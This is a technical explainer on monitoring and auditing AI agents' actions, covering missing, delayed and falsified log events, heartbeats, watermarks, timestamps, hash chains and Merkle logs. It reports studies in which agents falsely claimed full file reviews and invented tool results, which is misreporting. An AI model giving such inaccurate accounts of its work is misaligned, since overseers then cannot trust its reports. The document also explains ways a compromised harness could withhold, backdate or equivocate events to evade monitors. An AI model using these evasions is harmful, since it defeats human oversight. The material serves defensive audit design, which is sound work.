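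A gap shows how many events are missing but not what they contained. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) describes earlier work on monitors that enter a special state when they meet a lost event and then continue with the valid events that follow. How much the missing content matters depends on the rule. For a limit of 30 emails an hour, a monitor that has received 27 events and found two missing numbers can still count 29 emails. For the approval rule, the claim stays undecided until somebody finds out what the two missing emails were.

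### The last event of a run

The monitor can detect a missing event only when an event with a higher number arrives. If the event for email 503 goes missing, the sequence looks complete until event 504 arrives, which may never happen if the agent's work ends with email 503. This is a serious weakness because an attacker who takes over an agent may need only one email to send out the data, and can then stop.

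The gateway can fix this with a closing count, an event recording that the run is over and that the agent's last email was number 503. But the closing count is now the last event and can itself get lost, so the monitor has to check that every run has one. This requires a list of runs from a source other than the harness. It is simpler for the gateway to publish the latest number for every registered agent once an hour, including agents that sent nothing. For the firm, this adds 20,000 small events an hour to its 600,000 actions, an increase of about 3%.

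FIX, a protocol for exchanging financial trading messages, has a similar safeguard. Each side sends a heartbeat when it has sent nothing else for an agreed time. According to OnixS's *FIX 4.4 : Heartbeat &lt;0&gt; message*, one purpose of the heartbeat is to reveal that the last of a series of messages never arrived.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with the phases of a run, such as approvals and retries. A record without an approval phase may mean that nobody was asked to approve anything, or that the harness did not record the phase. The paper suggests that explicit markers for entering and leaving each phase may be necessary to tell these cases apart. If the harness writes the markers, they can help detect accidental gaps, but not cases where the harness leaves out both the phase and its markers.

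### What survives when the logs are missing

It is hard even to measure how much is missing. Nian, Yuan and colleagues define an action coverage rate:

$$ACR = \frac{\text{relevant actions with at least some record}}{\text{all relevant actions}}$$

The denominator includes unrecorded actions, so the firm can't calculate it from its own event archive. If the firm counted only archived actions, the result would always be 100%.

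Text that an agent wrote may survive after the logs have gone. Nian, Yuan and colleagues report results from a method called implicit execution tracing, which Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, describe in full. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to a set of probabilities. Under this method, each agent has a secret key that shifts the probabilities slightly in a pattern of its own. An auditor who holds all the keys can later calculate *x<sub>j</sub>(a)*, a measure of how well token *j* fits the pattern of agent *a*, and average it over a window of *w* tokens:

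$$f(t,a) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1} x_j(a)$$

The agent with the highest average likely wrote that stretch of text. The auditor then looks for changes in that agent's lead over the runner-up to find where one agent's text ends and another's begins.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two existing watermarking schemes assigned 74% to 84% correctly, and two language models given only the text assigned at most 32% correctly. Much of the benefit therefore comes from marking the text in advance, and this method's way of marking it adds a smaller improvement.

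A harder test was to identify which agent had caused a failure from transcripts of failed runs. With the agents' names removed, three standard procedures identified the correct agent in at most 4% of cases. Tracing raised this to between 22% and 24%, compared with 33% to 54% when the names were present. Even with tracing, the procedures found the decisive step in at most 15% of cases. An auditor could use such results as leads, but they are far too unreliable to establish who was responsible.

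The method also assumes that every agent applies its key when it writes. Nian, Cao and colleagues exclude deliberate suppression or forgery of the signal from their scope, and note that heavy rewriting gradually erases it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues list recovery against an adversary as an open problem. They also acknowledge that they developed the tools their evidence relies on.

The method could help the firm if a supplier complained about an email that has no event and forwarded the text. The auditor might be able to show that agent 7,312 drafted the email, but the text alone would not establish whether anyone had approved it, and the inquiry depends on the supplier's complaint. An unrecorded payment or shell command may leave no text to examine. Nian, Yuan and colleagues point out that no later analysis can recover a field that a policy depends on if the field is absent from every record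 and left no other trace.

### Accidental loss and deliberate withholding

Events go missing for many innocent reasons. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) mentions networks that lose messages, real-time systems that drop monitoring to meet deadlines, and web services that suppress monitoring to keep response times down. It shows how to build monitors that limit the effect of such losses on their verdicts, given a model of which events may go missing, but someone who deliberately hides events has no reason to follow that model.

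The harness's design can also cause omissions. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents. In 19 of 28 runs, its record lacked tool calls that the model had made. The harness rejects any reply that contains several calls or an invalid argument, and it records neither the reply nor the rejection, so the record shows no sign that anything is missing. In a separate test, the researchers made another harness leave out one of the model's replies, and two language models that examined the records could not distinguish them from complete ones.

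With an independent record, an auditor can at least test whether the losses are random. Suppose the mail gateway recorded 100,000 external emails in a week, 40 of them without a grant, and ten of the 100,000 have no event from a harness. If the losses were random, finding even one of the 40 among those ten would be surprising, and the chance of finding three or more would be less than one in 100 million.

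Such a result would show that the losses are selective, but not that anyone intended them. A second email tool that nobody had connected to the approval step or the event code would produce the same pattern. The auditor would then have to find out from people and change records, rather than the event stream, when the losses began, which change to the code or settings came just before, and who made it.

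Deliberate withholding on a small scale is much harder to detect. If the firm's 1,440 ordinary losses a day are random, the daily total will typically vary by about 38, enough to hide one withheld email. Reducing accidental losses would probably help more than improving the statistics. If there were only 20 unexplained gaps a year, staff could investigate every one, provided the numbering makes the gaps visible.

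If intent is hard to prove, the firm has to decide how to treat missing records. Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty. Treating every missing record as a violation would punish teams for crashes and lost disks. But if a published violation leads to "contradicted" and a withheld one only to "undecidable", a team that has broken the rule has a reason to withhold the event. The firm can weaken this incentive by requiring teams to record events and treating any missing event as a breach of that requirement, whatever the reason. The auditor then has to prove only that the event is missing. A small allowance for ordinary failures would make this fairer to honest teams, but a dishonest team would then know how many emails it could hide.

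## Delayed events

Until a delayed event reaches the monitor, the monitor has the same records as it would if the event had been withheld and would never arrive. The firm requires each harness to publish an event within ten seconds of an external action, but the monitor can't start a ten-second countdown for an email it has no record of. It can, however, check whether the harness is still running and sending messages on time.

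### Slow, stopped or silent

Suppose the monitor has received nothing from agent 7,312's harness since 10:00. The harness may have crashed at 10:00, or a congested network may be holding back its messages until 10:05. At 10:01 the monitor can't tell which. Waiting longer doesn't settle the matter, because the delay might be an hour instead of five minutes. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, call a system asynchronous if it has no bound on message delay, clock drift or the time a program needs for one step. In such a system, a crashed process looks the same as one that is only "very slow".

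If network delay had a known upper limit, a monitor could tell when a harness had stopped sending messages. For example, if the harness sent a message every ten seconds and the network always delivered within two, a silence of more than 12 seconds would prove that the harness had stopped. In practice, unexpected load can delay messages beyond any such limit, so the limit holds only with some probability. Even if it always held, the agent might still be emailing suppliers after its harness stopped sending messages.

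Chandra and Toueg's response was to work with detectors that make mistakes. A failure detector keeps a list of the processes it suspects of having crashed, and it can take a process off the list again. They classify detectors by two properties. For a single monitor whose list at time *t* is *S(t)*, the strict versions are

$$\text{completeness:}\quad p \text{ crashes} \implies \exists t\ \forall t' \ge t:\ p \in S(t')$$

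$$\text{accuracy:}\quad p \in S(t) \implies p \text{ has crashed by time } t$$

Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every crashed process permanently. A detector that always suspects all 20,000 harnesses is complete, but it can't distinguish crashed harnesses from running ones. Accuracy means that the detector doesn't suspect processes that haven't crashed. Few real systems can avoid false suspicions entirely, so Chandra and Toueg also define eventual accuracy, which allows them only until some unknown time.

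In one type of failure detector, each process regularly sends a heartbeat to show that it is alive. If no heartbeat arrives before a timeout, the detector suspects that the process has failed. If a heartbeat arrives later, the detector drops the suspicion and lengthens the timeout for that process. No algorithm can guarantee both completeness and even eventual accuracy in a fully asynchronous system, but in many practical systems the timeouts grow long enough that the detector stops wrongly suspecting live processes.

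This theory assumes that processes fail only by crashing, but an attacker who controls a harness could deliberately send its heartbeats late, so that the monitor keeps lengthening the timeout and later takes an hour to detect that the heartbeats have stopped. A firm that uses adaptive timeouts should therefore cap them.

If the firm replaces agent 7,312 because it suspects the agent has failed, but the agent was only slow, the supplier may get two orders. Chandra and Toueg mention a system called Isis that forces a wrongly suspected process to crash, so that the suspicion becomes true. The firm could get a similar effect by revoking the old harness's credentials before it starts the new one, but this wouldn't recall an order the old harness had already sent.

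### False alarms among 20,000 agents

If each of the 20,000 harnesses sends a heartbeat every ten seconds, the monitor receives 2,000 heartbeats a second, or 172.8 million a day. The rate per second is three times the firm's 667 ordinary events, although a heartbeat can be much smaller than an ordinary event. If one heartbeat in a million arrives after the timeout, the monitor raises about 173 false alarms a day.

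Earlier, each of the firm's harnesses crashed once every 30 days on average, or about 667 real crashes a day in total. Roughly one alarm in five would then be false. That is tolerable if each alarm triggers an automatic restart, but not if a security officer has to investigate each one.

A longer timeout produces fewer false alarms but leaves real silences undetected for longer. The table assumes that each extra ten seconds of timeout cuts the share of late heartbeats tenfold. The last column is for an agent stuck in a loop that sends 300 emails a minute while its harness publishes nothing.

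| Timeout since the last heartbeat | Late heartbeats | False alarms a day | Time to notice a real stop | Most emails sent before the alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 seconds | 1 in 100,000 | 1,728 | 5 to 15 seconds | 75 |
| 25 seconds | 1 in 1,000,000 | 173 | 15 to 25 seconds | 125 |
| 35 seconds | 1 in 10,000,000 | 17 | 25 to 35 seconds | 175 |
| 45 seconds | 1 in 100,000,000 | 2 | 35 to 45 seconds | 225 |

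On these figures, 35 or 45 seconds looks better, because ten more seconds lead to at most 50 extra emails and remove nine-tenths of the false alarms. Real delays are unlikely to be so regular. When a network link fails, thousands of heartbeats go missing together, and no reasonable timeout prevents a burst of alarms. A monitor that loses contact with all 20,000 harnesses at once should first check the broker and its own connection.

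Heartbeats don't expose a harness that keeps running but holds back one incriminating event. Suppose agent 7,312 emails a customer list to an outside address at 10:20. Its harness sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and publishes the events for the agent's other emails, but holds this one back. All 8,640 of the day's heartbeats arrive on time. A heartbeat is evidence that a program is running and can reach the monitor, but contains no information about any particular email. Adding a count of published events to each heartbeat wouldn't help, because the same harness would do the counting.

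### The Agent Status Protocol

In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) propose a common way for agents built on different frameworks to report their status. Agents send short messages to a status server, which passes the current state of every agent to dashboards and other programs. The draft is version 0.1, dated 16 October 2026. It contains no test results, and no standards body has endorsed it.

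The draft is quite specific about missing reports:

- Each agent declares a heartbeat interval of between 1 and 300 seconds. Any other event it sends about itself also counts as a heartbeat.
- After 2.5 intervals with no event, the server must mark the agent "unreachable". For a ten-second interval, this takes 25 seconds.
- The server should keep the agent's last known tasks on display but mark them as stale.
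- Any new event from the agent ends the unreachable state. If the agent stays silent for a further period, for which the draft recommends 24 hours, the server may treat it as offline.

The factor of 2.5 allows for one lost heartbeat and some variation in delay. At the firm's scale, if the network loses one heartbeat in 10,000, independently of the others, a 15-second timeout would produce 17,280 false alarms a day from lost heartbeats alone. With a 25-second timeout, lost heartbeats would cause a false alarm only when two in a row went missing, which would happen about twice a day.

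An optional check detects agents that are running but stuck. The agent includes a progress counter in its heartbeats, and if the counter stops rising during active work, the server marks the agent "stalled". Waiting for a person's approval doesn't count as a stall. The draft also recommends sending heartbeats from the agent's main loop, since a separate thread could keep sending them after the main loop freezes.

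As a second option, when heartbeats stop, the server may send a request to an address that the agent registered earlier. This helps to distinguish an agent that has stopped from one that is still running but not reporting. If the agent answers, the fault is probably in its reporting. The firm would want to treat an answer as more worrying than no answer, because the agent may be acting without a record.

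The server uses sequence numbers to handle late reports. It adds an old event to the history but doesn't let that event overwrite the current state. Agents may also store events during a short outage and send them together afterwards. The draft doesn't require agents to wait for the server's reply before acting.

Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised agent can send correct heartbeats and false states indefinitely. Their main safeguard is to accept reports about an agent from other components, such as a supervisor program or another agent whose calls keep timing out, and to show these next to the agent's own reports. This could reveal an agent that falsely reports that it is healthy, but it would reveal the 10:20 email only if one of those components had observed it. The protocol's messages also exclude prompts, model outputs and user data, so the firm would still need its ordinary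 events to check the email rule.

### When a window closes too early

Many rules apply to a period of time, so the monitor has to decide when it has all the events from that period. *The Dataflow Model* (Akidau, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes event time, when something happened, from processing time, when a system observes the record of it. The gap changes constantly with network delays and load. An email that an agent sends at 10:58 belongs to the hour from 10:00 to 11:00, even if its event reaches the monitor at 11:07.

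Stream-processing systems handle this with a watermark, an estimate of the event time up to which all events have arrived. When the watermark passes 11:00, the system closes the window for the previous hour and publishes its result. Akidau, Begoli and colleagues (2021), in *Watermarks in Stream Processing Systems*, define a correct watermark *w* by a condition on every event *i*, which happened at time *e(i)* and arrived at time *p(i)*:

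$$w(p(i)) < e(i)$$

The watermark must not reach an event's time before that event arrives. It must also never move backwards and must eventually pass every point in time. A system needs some such signal before it can draw conclusions from missing data. Without one, it can't tell whether a drop in the number of events is real or the events are still on their way.

The firm can't be sure a watermark is correct because it doesn't know which events have occurred but not yet arrived, so most systems estimate the watermark. One method subtracts a fixed delay from the latest event time received, and another waits for a fixed period. Akidau, Begoli and colleagues found that both methods wait too long when a system is running well and not long enough when something goes wrong. They got better results by continuously measuring recent delays and choosing a wait that covers most of them, for instance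 99.9%.

Suppose the firm limits each agent to 30 external emails an hour and, judging by recent delays, ten seconds is long enough to wait after the hour ends. Agent 7,312's harness loses its connection shortly before 10:58 and reconnects at 11:07.

| Processing time | What happens | Emails counted for 10:00–11:00 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11:00:00 | the hour ends | 30 | none yet |
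| 11:00:10 | the watermark passes 11:00 | 30 | within the limit |
| 11:07:00 | the event for an email sent at 10:58 arrives | 31 | over the limit |

The first verdict was wrong, even though the monitor counted correctly. The monitor can now ignore the late event or recompute the result. In a similar example from *The Dataflow Model*, a system publishes a sum of 5 for a two-minute window and replaces it with 14 when a late value of 9 arrives. If other calculations have already used the old result, the system may also have to send a retraction. For example, a second program that counts how many agents broke the limit each day would need to move agent 7,312 from one group to the other.

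Ignoring late events makes sense for an advertising estimate but rarely for an audit. The firm could keep a count for every agent and hour for 90 days, which comes to 43.2 million counts. To recognise duplicates, it would also need to store a 16-byte identifier for each of the 14.4 million daily actions, or about 21 GB over the 90 days. The counts and identifiers would easily fit on one disk.

The monitor can report a violation as soon as it finds the 31st email, but it has to wait for the watermark before reporting that the count is within the limit.

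Silent harnesses also delay rules about the whole population. To add up all payments to one account, the monitor needs events from every harness, so the slowest harness delays the total. One that has stopped would hold back the total for all 20,000, and with 667 crashes a day, some harness will nearly always be down. The stream processor Apache Flink lets a source without data mark itself as idle, and then leaves it out when calculating the watermark. If the firm did the same for silent harnesses, the totals would appear on time but would no longer cover every agent. The monitor should publish the list of excluded harnesses with each total, since an attacker could have silenced one of them.

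All of this relies on the event time that the harness writes. When the harness records the late email at 11:07, it could wrongly give 11:07 as the time the email was sent. If agent 7,312 sends 12 other emails between 11:00 and 12:00, the monitor then counts 30 for the first hour and 13 for the second, and finds no violation in either. The broker can add the time at which it stored each event, but here that is also 11:07, so it seems to confirm the wrong send time.

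### What a trusted timestamp establishes

An outside timestamping service can prevent some false dates. *RFC 3161* (Adams, 2001) describes a protocol in which a trusted third party, called a Time Stamp Authority, supplies evidence that a piece of data "existed before a particular time". The harness sends the authority a cryptographic fingerprint of the event and gets back a signed statement with the time. The authority doesn't need to read the event, and it can't check whether the recorded action, such as sending an email, took place.

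Timestamps from an honest authority limit backdating, but they don't limit how late an event is recorded. If a manager writes an approval on Thursday for an email sent on Monday, the authority will not give the approval a Monday timestamp. But an email event timestamped 11:07 could describe an email sent at 11:06, at 10:58 or the previous week. It could even describe one sent at 11:30, since the harness could have prepared the record in advance.

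For the firm's approval rule, two genuine timestamps can therefore give a misleading order:

1. At 10:05, agent 7,312 sends an email without a grant.
2. At 10:15, a manager issues a grant for it, and the approval service has the grant timestamped.
3. At 10:20, the harness writes its event for the email and has that timestamped too.

The auditor finds an approval timestamped 10:15 and an email event timestamped 10:20. Both timestamps are correct, but the email went out at 10:05, ten minutes before the approval. The approval's timestamp proves that the approval existed by 10:15. The auditor also needs proof that the email went out after 10:15, and the later timestamp on the harness's record can't provide it because it only shows when the harness recorded the email.

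### No action before its event

The firm can reverse the order and require that no external email goes out until the broker has acknowledged an event for it. The intent event described earlier already works this way if the harness follows the rule. A component outside the harness's control has to enforce the rule in case the harness doesn't. For example, a mail gateway could refuse any email that arrives without a signed receipt from the broker, and compare the email's recipient and contents with those in the event. The harness could still put false information into event fields that the gateway can't check.

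| | Event after the action | Event acknowledged before the action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival of the event | at any later time, or never | before the email leaves |
| Added delay for each action | none | about 10 milliseconds |
| Crash between the two steps | an email without an event | an event without an email |
| Broker unavailable | emails continue, events arrive late | emails stop |

The receipt also gives the auditor the missing evidence about time. If the broker acknowledged the intent event at 10:15:02 and the gateway enforces the rule, the email can't have left before then. An outcome event can establish the latest time the email could have left, if it contains something the harness could learn only after the mail server accepted the email, such as an unpredictable identifier from the server. If that event has a trusted timestamp of 10:15:04, the email left between 10:15:02 and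 10:15:04.

The added delay is small. At 10 milliseconds per action, 600,000 actions an hour add 6,000 seconds of waiting across all the agents, or 0.3 seconds per agent. An agent that made 500 small database changes in a row would wait five seconds, but the firm could avoid this by letting one event cover the whole batch.

Availability is the larger cost, because an email now needs two systems to work instead of one. If the mail server and the broker are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both are available for

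$$0.999 \times 0.999 \approx 0.998$$

of the time. Expected interruptions rise from about 8.8 hours a year to about 17.5. If the rule covered all external actions, the broker's 8.8 hours would hold up some 5.3 million of them a year.

### When the monitoring system is down

During an outage, the firm must either fail open, letting agents act without an acknowledged event, or fail closed and stop them. Failing open gives an attacker a reason to disable the broker first, since agents then act with no live monitoring. If the firm fails closed, any broker fault stops 20,000 agents. After a few stoppages, purchasing staff will probably ask for a way around the rule, and a permanent bypass would be worse than an occasional outage.

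An outage also delays events after it ends. If agents continue as normal for an hour and their harnesses save the events, 2.4 million events are waiting when the broker returns. New events keep arriving at 667 a second, so a monitor that can process 1,000 a second has only 333 a second to spare for the backlog and needs another two hours to clear it. A forbidden payment made at the start of the outage may be impossible to recover by the time the monitor processes it.

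The firm can make a different choice for each kind of action. Agents could keep reading documents and drafting replies while the harness saves the events for later. Payments and shell commands could stop at once. External emails might continue up to a limit of, say, three per agent, so that at most 60,000 go out without a live check. A component outside the harness has to count the emails, since a compromised harness could ignore the limit. Gosmar and colleagues similarly suggest running agents with reduced permissions if their monitor becomes unreachable or stalls, until monitoring resumes.

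Failing closed seems right for any action that the firm can't reverse but can safely postpone. A purchasing email, for example, can usually wait an hour. The choice is harder when delay does harm, as with an agent that shuts down overheating equipment. Such an agent probably needs to be able to act without the broker, with its events stored locally and a person told immediately that nobody is monitoring it live.

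## False, altered and inconsistent events

An event can reach the monitor on time and still be wrong. For example, if agent 7,312 emails a customer list to an outside address, the record of that email can be wrong in four ways, and a different mechanism detects each one.

| Fault | Example | What exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False when written | the harness enters the supplier's address as the recipient | a record of the same email that the harness did not write |
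| Changed afterwards | someone edits the recipient in the archive a week later | a hash chain or Merkle tree, if an outside party holds a recent hash |
| Attributed to the wrong agent | the event names agent 7,313 | a digital signature, if each agent has its own key |
| Different for different recipients | the monitor gets the supplier's address and the auditor gets the real one | a comparison of what the two received |

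### Events that are false from the start

Cryptography can't correct a false statement by the producer. In the *Hearsay* tests, a hash chain verified without error on records that Dai and colleagues had falsified. The firm can at least avoid relying on the agent's own account of its work. The harness can copy an email's recipient from the tool call's arguments, but a designer may be tempted to let the model write other fields, such as a summary of the steps it took.

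Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues measured how often such accounts are wrong in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). They gave 12 models five file-review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except one that refused three tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. All the files for a task fitted into each model's context, and they asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. A program then searched the record of tool calls and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model. A language model compared this result with the agent's report.

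In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of these runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review at the end, and in another 27.5% its final report didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers used large, nested collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these percentages are a poor guide to short tasks such as sending one email.

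Encouragingly for the firm, the tool-call records were enough to expose the false reports. Suppose a manager approves an order because agent 7,312 reported reading all 40 supplier contracts. The approval event is accurate, but the manager may have relied on a false statement. The harness could prevent this by attaching to each approval request a list of the files the agent opened.

A harness can also record a false event because a tool wrongly reported success. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had models call a tool that returned nothing usable. In the main test, on the older model Gemini 2.5 Flash, 14.1% of responses were dishonest, meaning that the model gave a value the tool hadn't supplied or invented a reason for refusing. The rate was 0% when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% when it reported "ok" and returned a redacted value. A harness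 that copied this "ok" into the event's outcome field would record a success, and the event would seem to support the model's invented answer. It is safer for the harness to check that a result has the expected form before recording a success.

### Signatures and the wrong agent

The harness adds a digital signature to each event using a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the event and that the event has not changed since. If an event names agent 7,313 but the signature matches agent 7,312's key, the monitor can reject it. To do this, the monitor needs a trusted list of which key belongs to which agent.

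When one harness signs for many agents with the same key, a valid signature identifies only the harness, which could attribute an event to any of its agents. An agent that can read the key file can sign any event, so the key should be in a separate process or a hardware device. The signature also has to cover the event's identifier and sequence number, or someone could copy a signed event, give it a new number and reuse the signature.

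Even a correct signature doesn't show who wanted the action. Pirch and colleagues tested whether an outsider could get an agent to message people it had no reason to contact, either by reusing the agent's messaging credentials or by asking the agent directly. The attack succeeded on all four agents they examined. A signed event would correctly identify the agent that sent such a message, but an investigator would still need to find out who had asked for it.

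### Linking events in a chain

Pirch and colleagues tampered with the logs of three of the four agents they examined. Most agents of this type keep their log in a simple JSON file, which a malicious add-on can overwrite. Signing each event separately would make edits detectable, but an attacker could still delete an event along with its signature without invalidating the remaining signatures.

A hash chain links the events together. A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value, 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same value. For event *e<sub>i</sub>*, the log stores

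$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

where *H* is the hash function and ∥ joins two pieces of data. If someone changes the recipient in event 501, the value *h*<sub>501</sub> changes, and so does every later hash. Deleting or reordering events breaks the chain in the same way.

However, an attacker who controls the whole log can recalculate all the later hashes. The chain protects old events only if somebody else, such as an auditor, holds a recent hash, and one 32-byte hash is enough to protect every event before it.

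Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, proposed a method for machines that can't contact a trusted computer all the time. The conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describes these steps:

1. The logging machine and a trusted machine share a secret key, *A*<sub>0</sub>.
2. For entry *j*, the logging machine calculates the chain's current hash and a keyed checksum of it, which nobody can produce without the key *A<sub>j</sub>*.
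3. It calculates the next key, *A*<sub>*j*+1</sub> = *H*(*A<sub>j</sub>*), and permanently erases *A<sub>j</sub>*.

An attacker who takes over the machine after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Because nobody can run the hash function backwards, the attacker can't calculate the keys needed to forge earlier entries. The trusted machine can derive every key from *A*<sub>0</sub> and check the whole log. The attacker can still delete entries, but the trusted machine will detect this when it next communicates with the compromised machine.

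The method doesn't protect entries that the machine writes after the takeover, because the attacker controls what they contain. Schneier and Kelsey also point out that a machine with a reliable, permanent connection doesn't need the method, since it can send each entry elsewhere immediately. The firm's harnesses normally do this by publishing to the broker, so the method would be most useful for events that a harness stores locally during a broker outage. It is less useful to an auditor who distrusts the firm, because whoever runs the trusted machine knows *A*<sub>0</sub> and could forge the entire log.

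### Merkle trees and short proofs

An auditor checking one old email against a hash chain needs every entry between that email and a hash the auditor trusts. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that such a check could require 800 MB of data for a log of 80 million events. The paper's design, based on a Merkle tree, needed a 3 KB proof for the same check.

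A Merkle tree hashes events in pairs, then hashes the pairs of results, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left. Suppose a log has eight events, *e*<sub>0</sub> to *e*<sub>7</sub>, and *h*<sub>4:7</sub> stands for the hash that covers events 4 to 7. To prove that *e*<sub>5</sub> is in the log, the log server supplies *h*<sub>4</sub>, *h*<sub>6:7</sub> and *h*<sub>0:3</sub>. The auditor then calculates

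$$T_8 = H\Big(h_{0:3} \,\|\, H\big(H(h_4 \,\|\, H(e_5)) \,\|\, h_{6:7}\big)\Big)$$

and compares the result with the root. If they match, *e*<sub>5</sub> is in the log at that position. This is an inclusion proof. It needs one hash for each level of the tree, so its length grows with the logarithm of the number of events:

$$\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$$

A proof for one entry in a log of a million therefore takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. At one event per action, the firm collects about 1.3 billion events in 90 days, and a proof for any one of them would take 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

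A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown since an earlier check. Suppose the auditor saved the root *T*<sub>4</sub> when the log had four events. When the log has eight, the server supplies *h*<sub>4:7</sub>, and the auditor checks that *H*(*T*<sub>4</sub> ∥ *h*<sub>4:7</sub>) equals the new root. If it does, the first four events are unchanged. Logs whose size isn't a power of two need more hashes. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) gives an example in which a log grows from seven entries to 13 and the proof needs six hashes.

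These proofs expose tampering only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach therefore have each client immediately pass the signed root it receives to auditors, and assume at least one auditor is incorruptible. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, more than the firm's 667.

An inclusion proof also doesn't show that a search result is complete. If the auditor asks for all of agent 7,312's external emails, the server could return 400 valid ones and leave out another that is also in the log. Crosby and Wallach address this by adding a summary of the events below each branch of the tree, such as whether any is an external email. The hashes cover these summaries, so the server has to show that a branch contains no matches before skipping it. An external email would still be missing from the results if the harness labeled it as internal.

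### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) describes a prototype that combines these methods for AI agents. For each action, the prototype records the proposed tool call, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also records the sources the agent had consulted, the agent's software versions, and which agent, if any, had delegated the task. The paper recommends that each approval include the approver's signature over the specific action, which would help establish who wanted it.

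The prototype links events in a hash chain and groups every 100 into a Merkle tree, a batch it calls an epoch. It then combines the tree's root *M<sub>t</sub>* with the previous epoch's result:

$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$$

It publishes *R<sub>t</sub>* on a public blockchain, a shared database that many independent computers maintain and no single party can easily rewrite. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this anchoring. The events stay off the blockchain.

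The system was timed on artificial workloads of 10,000 events, with one layer added at a time. A separate test checked whether it detected tampering at ten positions in a log.

| Layers in use | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Forks detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 0.03 ms | 272 | 0% | 0% |
| Structured format | 6.0 µs | 0.01 ms | 476 | 0% | 0% |
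| Hash chain added | 48.2 µs | 0.08 ms | 477 | 90% | 0% |
| Merkle tree added | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 | 100% | 0% |
| Anchoring added | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 | 100% | 100% |

The full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes compared with the plain log. The abstract says it adds 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those are the system's totals. For the firm's 600,000 actions an hour, the added time would come to about 16 seconds of processing across all the harnesses. The delays of 30 milliseconds come from signing a blockchain transaction at the end of each epoch, which a real deployment could do in the background.

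The hash chain alone missed changes to the last event, because no later event contained its hash. A fork is a second version of the log that splits off from the first. Each version is valid on its own, so the system could detect forks only once it had an anchored root to compare them with. The detection rates mostly confirm that the code does what the mathematics predicts, but they don't show how well the system would withstand a resourceful attacker.

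At the paper's assumed fees, anchoring 100,000 events in epochs of 100 would cost about 2.30 dollars on a low-cost blockchain. The cost depends on the number of anchors, so pooling events is much cheaper. If the firm kept one log for all its agents and anchored it every ten seconds, it would pay about 20 dollars a day. Separate logs for 20,000 harnesses, anchored equally often, would cost nearly 400,000 dollars a day. An attacker who took over the machine that kept the pooled log could still rewrite the last ten seconds, or roughly 1,700 actions.

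Bindschaedler and colleagues call completeness "an explicit non-goal", so the recorder doesn't solve the problem of withheld events. They suggest running the component that calls tools on hardware that can prove which code it is running. This would make it harder for an action to bypass the recorder, but they haven't built it. They also think a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for a firm's internal audits, and that public anchoring is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral record-keeper.

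### Two versions of the same log

A signed Merkle log doesn't by itself prevent equivocation. The firm could keep one log for the monitor, in which agent 7,312 emailed the supplier, and another for the auditor, in which the same agent emailed the outside address. Each log's inclusion and consistency proofs would verify against that log.

A broker makes it harder for a harness to equivocate, that is, to send different versions of an event to different subscribers, because all subscribers to a topic receive the same stored event. But if a firm stores each payment event in two topics, one organized by agent and the other by recipient, the harness can publish a payment as 90 dollars to one and 9,000 dollars to the other. A program that matches the two copies by event identifier and compares them would catch this. Whoever operates the broker or the log can still send different versions to different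 subscribers.

Certificate Transparency faces the same problem with website certificates, the files that browsers use to check that they have reached the right site. Its logs are public so that site owners can look for wrongly issued certificates. According to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, Google Chrome accepts certain certificates only with proof that they are in a known log. A dishonest log operator could show a victim's browser a log with a fraudulent certificate and show everyone else a log without it.

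An operator equivocates when it shows different versions of its log to different clients. To catch this, outside parties compare checkpoints, which state the log's size and root and are signed by the operator. If two checkpoints have the same size but different roots, the signatures prove the equivocation to anyone, and the operator could only claim that someone else had taken over the server or its key. If the sizes differ, the parties ask for a consistency proof between the two checkpoints. The operator also has to keep the victim on the false version permanently, because any later checkpoint must extend the one the victim already holds. A single comparison with another client, even months later, would expose the fraud.

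Someone still has to compare the checkpoints. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) observed that most proposed systems relied on a gossip protocol, in which users pass checkpoints to one another, but that the few existing gossip protocols weren't suitable for near-term deployment.

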